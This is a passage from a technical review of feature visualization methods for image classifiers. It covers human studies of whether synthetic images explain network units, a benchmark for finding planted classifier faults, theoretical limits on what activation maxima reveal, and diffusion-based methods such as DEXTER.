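A smaller study with 42 people used the same kind of question as Fel and colleagues, in which a square hid part of a photograph. For internal units, participants were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the Fourier method. These figures come from nine units. Because no group answered without synthetic images, they do not show how much any of the methods helped.

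### What the reference photographs contribute

VITAL's pictures are clear partly because the search once again uses real photographs. When it visualizes a class, the standard loss does not include the class score. The classifier's earlier layers determine which features of the photographs the search reproduces, but the weights that turn those features into a "dumbbell" score have no effect. If most of the reference photographs show an arm, the picture will probably include one even if the classifier ignores arms. The dumbbells in *Inceptionism* were much less clear, but they allowed a stronger conclusion about the classifier.

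The choice of layers adds to the problem. When Görgün and colleagues matched only the early layers of ResNet-50, the images reproduced mainly colors and textures. These layers respond to the color of a lawn whether or not later layers use it. Matching only the deeper layers gave more structure but also more noise, so they matched both sets.

They also tested how much the images depend on the reference set by gradually adding photographs from other classes to it, up to 20. The share of ResNet-50 images that CLIP recognized fell from 66.6 to 47.3 percent, while ResNet-50 itself still gave 99.9 percent of the images the intended label. The classifier had not changed, so the decline came entirely from the references, and it was not visible in the classifier's own accuracy. Using photographs that were not in the training data caused a smaller drop, to 61.6 percent.

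Relevance weighting can reduce this influence for classes as well as internal units. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the standard picture showed the whole mushroom, while the weighted one showed mainly the cap. If the relevance scores are right, the stem appeared in the standard picture because it was in the photographs, and it mattered little to the classifier. Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between making an image interpretable to people and making it faithful to the classifier's reasoning. They use the unweighted version for classes, which favors interpretability.

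An investigator who has 50 photographs of a class could also look at them directly. The method adds more for internal units, where relevance weighting can separate a beak from the grass around it. For units that respond to several subjects, the researchers grouped the top patches into clusters and made a picture for each. For one ResNet-50 channel, this produced separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body, where MACO had produced a single confusing image.

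### Vision transformers

The results of activation maximization on a transformer depend on the choice of unit. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that standard methods give uninterpretable, adversarial-looking images for the keys, queries and values, which are the short lists of numbers that a transformer uses to compute attention, but work better for features elsewhere in the network. The activations of these features across the patches of a photograph also worked much like an attribution map, highlighting the regions that contained the feature. In a transformer trained as part of CLIP, some units responded to abstract themes such as morbidity, whereas networks trained on images alone had units for physical objects and shapes.

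Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They used Fourier coordinates, random transformations and 1,000 steps of ascent. For the transformer, they treated each position in the token vectors as the equivalent of a channel and combined its values across all tokens. Every network's images for the "ladybug" class had red and black spots. The smallest convolutional network repeated whole ladybugs across the picture, while the transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. Images for the transformer's first two layers showed dots and stripes, and those for the fifth showed complex patterns across the whole image.

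Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the diffuse images to attention, which combines information from the whole picture starting at the first layer. They also note that larger networks seemed to give more abstract images. Their transformer had 86 million weights and their largest convolutional network 25.6 million, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and design. They judged the images by eye and did not test them on other people. Fel and colleagues did test people, and found that the odds of a correct answer were about 40 percent lower for the transformer they tested than for ResNet-50.

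The method itself may cause some of the difficulty. Fel and colleagues measured the excess of fine detail using a transformer and the same kind of Fourier coordinates. Zhu and Cangelosi found another possible artifact when they slightly altered photographs to change their labels. The alterations for the transformer formed a grid, possibly because the network divides images into patches. A diffuse image of a ladybug may therefore result from a poor search rather than a diffuse representation of ladybugs in the network.

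The structure in VITAL's clear images of transformer classes could have come from the photographs rather than the classifier. Better evidence comes from *Plug-In Inversion* (2022), whose search uses no photographs. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues replaced penalties that need adjusting for each network with a fixed set of random transformations. To their knowledge, they were the first to produce successful class images from vision transformers trained on ImageNet. When Görgün and colleagues ran this method on ViT-L/32, CLIP recognized 38.5 percent of the images, compared with 17.5 percent for MACO and 10.3 percent for the Fourier method. The transformer's class scores must therefore contain a good deal of recognizable structure that the other two searches missed.

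Single neurons may also be poor units to interpret in these networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares them with directions found by sparse autoencoders in three transformers, including CLIP. Human raters found the directions more interpretable in every layer. They judged each neuron or direction from real images and patches that strongly activated it, so the difference did not depend on image synthesis.

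## Whether the images inform people and reflect normal processing, 2020 to 2026

For about ten years, the researchers who developed these methods judged the pictures mostly by eye. But a viewer may learn little about what a unit does from a clear picture, or draw the wrong conclusion from a convincing one. In 2020, researchers began to measure whether people who have seen the pictures can predict how the network responds to photographs.

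### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe was the first test of how well people predict activations inside a network, rather than its final labels. They used channels of GoogLeNet and averaged each channel's activation over all positions. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. In two of the three conditions, the screen also showed nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it least. These were other photographs in one condition and synthetic images made by the method of *Feature Visualization* in the other. The third condition had no reference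 images.

Ten people familiar with such networks took the first test, which covered 45 channels. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic references, 92 percent with photographs, and close to the 50 percent expected by chance with no references. If someone knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is $k + (1-k)/2$. By this formula, participants knew 64 percent of the answers with synthetic references and 84 percent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

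Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised when these helped participants more than the synthetic images did. The result held in a second experiment, in which 10 experts and 13 non-experts did about equally well. With a single reference image, participants were right 64 percent of the time if it was synthetic and 73 percent if it was a photograph. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, the scores rose to 72 percent for synthetic images and 91 percent for photographs, so adding photographs helped more than adding synthetic images.

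Critics had suspected that published pictures look clear because researchers choose the clearest ones. The first experiment included nine channels that researchers had picked for their readable pictures. Participants did slightly better on these than on random channels, but the difference was not significant, and photographs still helped more.

The comparison may favor photographs because participants also choose between two photographs. The references and the correct answer also come from the same small group of extreme images. If most of them show dogs on grass, a participant can match them by their overall look without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a network treats natural inputs. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but it doesn't show that the participants understood what caused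 the activation.

The synthetic images also activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the search at the photographs' activation level, the images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features. In this network, readable features therefore seem to form only when the activation is far outside its normal range, which Berkes and Wiskott had treated as a warning sign. The gap depends on the network and the implementation, since Görgün and colleagues found that the same kind of synthetic image usually activated ResNet-50 units less than the top photographs did.

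### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

*Feature Visualization* had argued that optimization separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them, such as the branch under a bird. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that someone who knows what causes an activation should be able to predict how it changes when part of the image disappears.

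The researchers started with a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square with its average color. They tried every position and kept two copies, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The researchers recruited 50 crowd workers for each of five conditions, and each worker answered 18 questions.

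| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66 to 67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66 to 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 to 67% |

Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Synthetic images therefore helped a little but showed no advantage in the task their supporters had thought suited them best. Simple rules scored nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would be right about 63 percent of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch of the photograph.

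Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. But the task may be one where even a good explanation can't raise scores much. Even the blurred photographs, which directly indicated the patch that mattered, brought the score no higher than 67 percent. Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, and for some photographs the difference was small. A square of fixed size also can't always cover exactly the part that matters. The synthetic images gave no measurable advantage over photographs in this experiment, but a modest advantage might have gone undetected.

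The answers also varied from person to person. Average agreement between participants was at most 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who saw photographs agreed with one another more than people who saw only synthetic images, perhaps because photographs are more familiar.

Both studies tested one way of making synthetic images, and their result may not apply to other methods. MACO and VITAL images led to better scores on similar questions than Fourier images did. But neither of those tests had a group that saw ordinary dataset examples, so they do not show whether the newer images would have worked as well as photographs.

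### Larger and newer networks

The first two studies used a network from 2014, and there were reasons to expect newer ones to be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it may not need to use one unit for several unrelated features, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this expectation by repeating the two-photograph task with nine networks.

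The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others were first trained on 400 million captioned images. The researchers randomly chose 84 units from each network and tested each unit with 30 people. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

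With photographs as references, participants were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. The number of weights and the amount of training data made no practical difference, and participants did slightly worse with the ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than with GoogLeNet. Synthetic references were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both. The researchers made no synthetic images for the transformers because they considered a step in the available method hard to justify.

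Synthetic images tended to be less helpful for more accurate networks. This may be partly due to the method, which its developers had tuned mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not revisit every other choice. Results with photographs, which do not depend on this tuning, also showed no sign that newer networks are easier to understand.

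Synthetic images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, and more than those from any other network except GoogLeNet. Engstrom and colleagues had shown that robust networks produce more recognizable pictures, and this result suggests that the pictures are also more informative. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for the robust network.

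The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. In the easy version, the two photographs to choose between came from the very ends of the unit's activation range. In the next version, the references stayed the same, but the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than about 99 percent of photographs did. Scores fell sharply with photographic references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. They fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which the researchers tested only with photographic references.

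Both kinds of reference thus taught people what the most extreme images look like and much less about how the unit usually behaves. The harder version would be unfair if the unit responded to something different at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapers off smoothly. This makes such a difference less likely but does not rule it out, because a unit could respond most to cats and somewhat less to cars, and the activations for the two could still blend into one smooth curve.

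Studies like this are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop an automatic measure that agrees with human judgment. They first tried measuring how narrowly a unit's activation was concentrated in the image and how rarely the unit became active, but neither predicted how well people understood the unit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel returned to the problem in 2024 with *Measuring mechanistic interpretability at scale without humans*.

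### Finding faults planted in a classifier

An archetype can be used to predict activations on ordinary photographs or to find a fault that no test photograph reveals. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for the second use by planting faults in a ResNet-50 and testing whether synthetic images helped people find them. Because they knew which faults they had planted, they could grade each explanation against those faults instead of judging how natural it looked.

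Each fault, called a trojan, linked a trigger to a wrong label. The researchers planted 12 of them by training the network further on ImageNet with a small number of altered images or labels:

- Four triggers were small **patches** pasted into a photograph. A smiley face, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8 percent of the time.
- Four were **styles** applied to a whole photograph. With the texture of elephant skin, the network always answered "ice cream".
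- Four were **natural objects** already present in a photograph. A fork made the network answer "cicada" 30.8 percent of the time.

Some of the patches and styles worked only in photographs of one class. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. The network's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have revealed little.

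Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis tools. Four were versions of feature visualization that maximized either the score of the faulty class or the activations of ten internal units that strongly raised that score. These versions represented the image either by Fourier coordinates or by a small network that turns a pixel's position into a color. Another tool, TABOR, was designed to detect trojans and searches for a compact trigger.

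The other four tools made patches that change the classifier's answer when pasted into other photographs. One searched over pixels. Another searched the internal activations of an image generator, and a new variant retrained the generator to produce many such patches. The last tool, SNAFUE, started from synthetic patches, looked for natural images that produced similar activations in the classifier, and kept those that fooled the classifier best.

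For each fault, participants saw ten images from one tool and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. There were 1,000 participants, 100 for each of the nine tools and 100 who saw the images from all of them.

SNAFUE, the two generator-based patch tools, and feature visualization of the faulty class using the small network did best on average. TABOR and the Fourier versions of feature visualization did worst. Even the best tools helped fewer than half the participants find the right trigger, and none worked for the style triggers. Visualizing the class score worked better than visualizing internal units that contribute to it, perhaps because those units also respond to many things unrelated to the fault.

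These results qualify the usual objection to generators. A generator might add grass behind a mower because the two occur together in photographs, but ordinary photographs don't connect forks with cicadas. If a search for "cicada" produces a fork, the connection must have come from the classifier. A strong prior can therefore help reveal a faulty association that the prior would not supply by itself. The benchmark doesn't show whether a generator's images are reliable for associations that are common in photographs, where the risk of a misleading picture is greatest.

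The benchmark also suggests that no single prior is enough. Participants who saw images from all nine tools did best overall, though not by a significant margin. Different tools succeeded on different faults, in ways that were hard to predict.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger patch. Most struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector, so the synthesis tools achieved more with less information. To make the evaluation cheaper, they had CLIP answer the survey instead of people, but it did worse and was less consistent. They also launched a competition based on the benchmark.

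It is unclear how well the results apply to real faults. Twelve faults are a small sample, and choosing from eight options is easier than naming a trigger with no suggestions. Planted faults also tend to be unusually strong associations, so accidental faults may be harder to find. On the other hand, a tool can work as intended and still not reveal the fork, because drawing a cicada also raises the "cicada" score.

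### Whether synthetic images take the same path through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network processes synthetic images the same way it processes photographs. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behavior on photographs hardly changes. Most networks have not been altered this way, so the more practical question is whether ordinary networks process the two kinds of image alike.

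If a synthetic image raises the "cat" score by showing the features the network uses to recognize cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same internal units as those photographs, such as the units for paws. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues used the method of *Feature Visualization* to make ten synthetic images for each of ten randomly chosen classes in GoogLeNet. They compared these images with photographs that the network had labeled correctly.

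For a pair of images, they took all the activations in one layer, ranked them by size, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs of a synthetic image and a photograph of its class. If the average correlations are $s_{\text{same}}$, $s_{\text{diff}}$ and $s_{\text{syn}}$, the normalized similarity is

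$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the synthetic image resembles a photograph of its class as much as another photograph of that class does, and 0 means that it resembles it no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, if the correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, and 0.22 between a synthetic cat and a cat photograph, the value is (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2.

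The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic image of a cat was about as different from a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Two other measures of correlation showed the same pattern.

Some difference in the early layers would be acceptable, because a useful picture of a cat does not need the colors and textures of a photograph. A difference in the middle layers is more troubling, because researchers had described the units there as detectors of object parts, which the synthetic images are supposed to contain. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

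They also repeated the comparison with two other collections to check whether any unfamiliar image would fail the test. One had new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and the other had photographs of things outside those classes. Photographs of the same kind in these collections still resembled one another much more than the synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result.

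The test compares activations position by position, so a picture with several cat faces scattered across it will differ from a photograph with one face in the middle, even if the same channels respond to both. It covered only class scores, in one network and with one method of synthesis. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the difference in processing may explain why people learn more from photographs, but the earlier studies of GoogLeNet mostly used internal channels, which this test did not include.

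Passing the test wouldn't make a picture trustworthy either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the unit doesn't respond to the cow. Photographs pass automatically for the same reason, and a method like VITAL, which matches the activations of photographs layer by layer, would have a built-in advantage. The test can detect an image that excites a unit by an unusual route, but not one in which the prior has added something natural but irrelevant.

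### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

A more basic problem would remain even if the search always found the true maximum. Geirhos and colleagues ask what a viewer who knows a unit's maximum can conclude about its response to any other image. They treat the unit as a function $f$ whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. The viewer knows the exact inputs $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ that produce the highest and lowest activations, and the exact values of those activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The viewer can then use any rule to predict $f(x)$ everywhere from this information.

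A trivial rule is to guess the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every input, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule $D$ and any function $f$, there is another function $f'$ with the same four values for which

$$\sup_x \lvert f'(x) - D(x)\rvert \ge \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

A function of one variable shows why. Suppose the lowest activation is 0, at $x = 0.2$, and the highest is 1, at $x = 0.8$. One function that fits these values stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$, then climbs in a straight line to 1 at $x = 0.8$ and stays there. Another begins to climb at $x = 0.2$, reaches 1 at $x = 0.5$ and stays there. At $x = 0.5$, the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so a viewer can't tell whether the activation there is closer to the minimum or the maximum. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5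 in either case, and any other guess is worse for one of the two.

Both functions consist of three straight pieces, never decrease, and can be represented exactly by a small neural network. So knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network, even a trained one, doesn't help. "Trained" here means only that the function is the best fit to some set of data, which can be chosen to suit the proof. The table shows what the extremes guarantee under stronger assumptions.

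| What the viewer knows about the function | Can the viewer predict its value elsewhere? | Can the viewer tell whether the value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never decreases, or never increases | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
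| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Here "linear" includes functions with a constant added. "No" means that success is not guaranteed, although a viewer may succeed with a particular function.

A limit on steepness is the most relevant of these assumptions for real networks. Suppose the function in the example can change by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. If $L = 2$, its value at 0.5 can be at most 0 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, because it starts from 0 at $x = 0.2$. It must also be at least 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 to reach 1 at $x = 0.8$, so the viewer knows the value to within 0.1. But if $L$ is 3.34 or more, the value at that point could be anything from 0 to 1. Ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples, so their limit must be high. Robust classifiers change more slowly, which fits the finding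 that people learn more from their synthetic images.

The result for linear functions is more surprising, because the maximum of a linear unit seems to reveal its weights. If a linear function of two inputs $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1 has a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), it could be $f = a$ or $f = 1 - b$. At (1, 1), the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. The ambiguity arises because limits on each pixel put the extremes at the corners of the square. It disappears with the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used. A linear unit with its maximum of 5 at (0.6, 0.8) and its minimum of −5 at (−0.6, −0.8) must have weights (3, 4) and a constant of zero. The constraint on the search therefore affects how much the image reveals about the unit, as well as how the image looks.

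These worst-case results don't contradict the human studies. Participants did far better than chance in the easy version of the task, although the theorem rules out any guarantee of success. Viewers have expectations about how units usually behave, for example that a unit responding strongly to one dog's face will respond to others. Such expectations could be correct for most trained units without contradicting the theorem, but the evidence for them has to come from something other than the maximum. How often trained networks behave as viewers expect is an open question, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that answering it would require a much better understanding of training.

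They found one tentative clue in the human data for 84 GoogLeNet units. Starting from photographs that strongly activated each unit, they ran gradient ascent and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps (rank correlation −0.36), which fits the idea that simpler functions are easier to understand from their extremes. But a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had no relation to people's scores.

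The theory gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images, because the photographs that excite a unit most are also only a few points near the top of the function. Two functions can agree on all of these points and differ nearby. Scores drop steeply at the 99th percentile for both photographs and synthetic images, which suggests that this is a problem in practice.

### What synthetic images can add to photographs

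Supporters of feature visualization can point out that synthetic images do contain information, since they raised scores from near chance to 82 percent in the first study and from 60 to 67 percent in the second. People can also use both kinds of image together, so whether synthetic images help someone who already has photographs matters more than which kind is better alone.

The only direct evidence on whether combining synthetic images with photographs helps comes from the mixed condition of 2021. Participants who saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than those who saw nine photographs. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because even the blurred photographs did not raise scores in that task. The easier 2020 task could have shown a benefit more clearly, but it had no mixed condition.

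Individual cases suggest that the benefit of synthetic images may lie in forming hypotheses. For example, Yosinski and colleagues used a webcam to confirm that a dog-face channel also responded to flowers. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use synthetic images for exploration, not confirmation, and to look at dataset examples alongside them.

Looking through ordinary photographs might be enough to find some of the planted faults, but not all of them. Forks appear in ordinary photographs, and the altered network labeled nearly a third of the photographs containing forks "cicada". Someone who looked through the photographs with that label might have found the fault without any synthesis, but Casper and colleagues did not include a group that worked this way in their survey. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to show a wallet with the planted green star on it. To find that fault,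 an investigator without the altered images would have to synthesize the trigger or think of it independently.

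## Diffusion models as the image source, 2022 to 2026

None of the synthetic images in those tests came from diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs since about 2022. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, which several of the methods below use, learned from a very large collection of captioned images and can draw most things described in a short text, called a prompt. An investigator can therefore use one generator for classifiers with very different classes. But Stable Diffusion contains far more information about mowers and lawns than a classifier does, so the danger that the picture's content comes from the generator rather than the classifier is at least as great as before.

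### The denoising step and three ways to steer it

Training mixes an image $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a known proportion,

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

and teaches a network to estimate the noise from the mixture. The number $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at the first step, where the image is almost clean, and close to 0 at the last step $T$, where almost nothing but noise is left. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise $z_T$ and goes through the steps backward. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a rule called DDIM, which has two parts:

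$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon(z_t,t,C)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon(z_t,t,C)$$

Here $\epsilon(z_t,t,C)$ is the network's noise estimate and $C$ is the prompt, which a text encoder has turned into numbers. The first part estimates the clean image, and the second mixes this estimate with a smaller share of noise. Suppose a pixel's value is 1.0 when $\alpha_t = 0.64$, and the network estimates its noise as 0.5. The estimated clean value is then (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.875. If $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.96$, the pixel's next value is 0.98 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.957.

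The denoising autoencoder in the 2016 Plug & Play work approximated the gradient of $\log p(x)$ at a single, low noise level. A diffusion model gives this gradient at every noise level, as $-\epsilon(z_t,t,C)/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. The early denoising steps determine the image's layout, and the later ones its details. Stable Diffusion applies these steps to a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

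A classifier can steer this process in three ways. The first is to search for a prompt whose images activate the unit. The second is to search for the starting noise $z_T$, which determines the image together with the prompt because DDIM adds no further randomness. The third, called guidance, is to add the classifier's gradient to every denoising step. The weights of the classifier and the diffusion model stay fixed in all three.

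### Searching for a prompt

Since the diffusion model receives the prompt as numbers, an investigator can optimize those numbers in the same way as a latent code. DiffExplainer, which Pennisi and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes this approach. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write its objective as

$$c^* = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid c)}\,[s(x)]$$

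where $c$ is the encoded prompt and $s(x)$ is the unit's activation. In their version, the prompt consists of "photo of" and five vectors that the search can change freely. The final vectors usually don't match any words, so an investigator can look at the images but can't read the prompt.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the search to real words. They use BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and keep its weights fixed:

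1. Place a list of 768 adjustable numbers in front of a sentence with blanks, which begins "a picture of a" and can have several blanks joined by "with" and "and".
2. Let BERT score every entry in its vocabulary for each blank.
3. Choose one word per blank.
4. Give the finished sentence to Stable Diffusion to generate an image.
5. Run the image through the classifier, and backpropagate from the class probability to the 768 numbers.

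The third step is a problem for backpropagation, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the chosen word the same, and the gradient is then zero. DEXTER gets around this with a technique called Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise $g_j$ to each word's score $l_j$ and computes

$$o_j = \frac{\exp(l_j+g_j)}{\sum_k \exp(l_k+g_k)}$$

The word with the highest value goes into the sentence, but the backward pass uses the gradient of this smooth formula. For example, if "dog" has a score of 2 and "sled" a score of 1, adding noise of 0.1 and 1.5 gives totals of 2.1 and 2.5, so "sled" goes into the sentence. The smooth values are 0.40 and 0.60, so the gradient can still adjust both scores.

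The gradient was very weak after passing through all these networks, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second loss term that pulls each blank toward the word that has given the best average result so far. For prompts with several words, this term raised the share of images that the classifier recognized as the target class from 12 to 75 percent. A search takes about ten minutes per class.

They compared four kinds of prompt on 30 ImageNet classes, using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 100 images per class. An annotated version of ImageNet labels the five internal units most important to each class as all spurious for 15 of the classes, meaning that they respond to something other than the object itself, and as all core for the other 15. The table shows how often the classifier gave the images the intended label.

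| Prompt | Classes with spurious units (%) | Classes with core units (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For classes such as "tiger", the search gained almost nothing over using the class name alone. Stable Diffusion draws a tiger that most classifiers would recognize, so the picture reveals little about this particular classifier. The search was more useful for classes such as "snorkel", where the classifier relies on the surroundings, but results varied widely between classes. The third row may also understate what DiffExplainer can do, because a caption loses any information in the method's vectors that words do not express.

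### The study with 100 people

Carnemolla and colleagues also asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge images generated to visualize internal units. Each worker saw 15 images, some from DEXTER and some from DiffExplainer. Each image appeared beside a real photograph with a heatmap marking the area that activated the unit. Workers chose whether the generated image resembled the marked area in shape, color, texture, material, meaning or context, in several of these, or in none.

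DEXTER's images more often resembled the marked area in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's more often in shape, color or texture. Fewer workers answered "none" for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032). For one of the classes, "dogsled", none of the five most important units responded to a sled.

This study does not show that DEXTER's pictures are more faithful. If a unit responds to a texture, its picture should resemble its photographs in texture, and a coherent scene with the right subject could be the worse explanation. The workers also did not have to predict the classifier's responses, unlike participants in the studies that began in 2020.

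### Finding biases in words

DEXTER's prompts consist of words, so a bias can appear in them by name. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on two standard datasets. Waterbirds contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, mostly against matching backgrounds, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. CelebA contains celebrity faces. The task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.

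Four searches for "waterbird" returned "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", and four for "landbird" returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard". None of these words names a bird. Searches for blond hair returned "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

The researchers then used CLIP to compare the words with the photographs in each dataset. A waterbird photograph that matched the landbird words better went into a group of exceptions. They trained a new classifier to do well on its worst group and measured its accuracy there.

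| Training method | CelebA, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7 | 62.6 |
| Groups from the true labels | 90.0 | 89.9 |
| Groups from keywords in captions of misclassified photographs | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| Groups from LADDER, which uses a language model | 89.2 | 92.4 |
| Groups from DEXTER's words | 91.3 | 90.5 |

DEXTER's words were about as useful as the true groups. The researchers call the method data-free, but only the search for words is, because the grouping and retraining both require the photographs.

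The words are weaker evidence about the original classifier. If Stable Diffusion often draws blond hair when the prompt asks only for a woman, the word "woman" will raise the "blond" score even in a classifier that ignores gender. Similarly, a generated picture of a harbor may contain gulls, which could raise the "waterbird" score. An investigator could check by looking for pictures of harbors without birds that the classifier still labels "waterbird". The biases in these two datasets were already known, so there was little risk of being misled.

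A third test used two classifiers trained on FairFaces, a dataset balanced across demographic groups, to distinguish faces of people aged 20 to 29 from those aged 50 to 59. One classifier learned from equal numbers of men and women, and the other from a set in which men were overrepresented in the younger group and women in the older. DEXTER generated 50 images per class, GPT-4o mini captioned each one, and a second instance of the same model turned the captions into a report on possible bias.

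The reports correctly described both classes of the skewed classifier as biased and both classes of the balanced one as largely unbiased, but they did not isolate the cause the researchers had planted. The report on the younger class focused on skin tone and idealized facial features and mentioned the surplus of men last, as a slight tendency. A reader who did not know what the researchers had changed might well have looked for the wrong fault.

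The 100 workers rated the four reports 4.0 out of 5 on average. However, the researchers had told them beforehand which classifier was biased and how, so they could judge only whether a report fitted the answer they had been given. The reports also had an average similarity of 0.90 to reports written from training photographs. Without a score for mismatched reports, it is hard to tell how much of this similarity comes from their common format and subject.

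A check for invented findings is more convincing. The researchers took the most prominent visual cue from each of 30 ImageNet reports and added it to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]". The average share of images that the classifier recognized rose from 64.7 to 81.1 percent. The share rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100 percent for seven and fell for three. The clearest failure was "rifle", where adding the cue "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share by 17 points.

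Even here, the cue may have worked by helping the generator. The share rose from 0 to 79 percent for "puck" and from 6 to 57 percent for "space bar". If Stable Diffusion doesn't draw a hockey puck when asked for "a puck", a cue from the sport would specify which object to draw, and the share could rise regardless of what the classifier relies on.

In another check, the researchers started the search from a deliberately wrong word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The recognition rate was nearly the same, at 76.8 percent compared with 75.4 percent before. This shows that the search can move away from a bad starting point, but it does not test for associations inside Stable Diffusion, which stay the same wherever the search begins.

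### Searching for the starting noise

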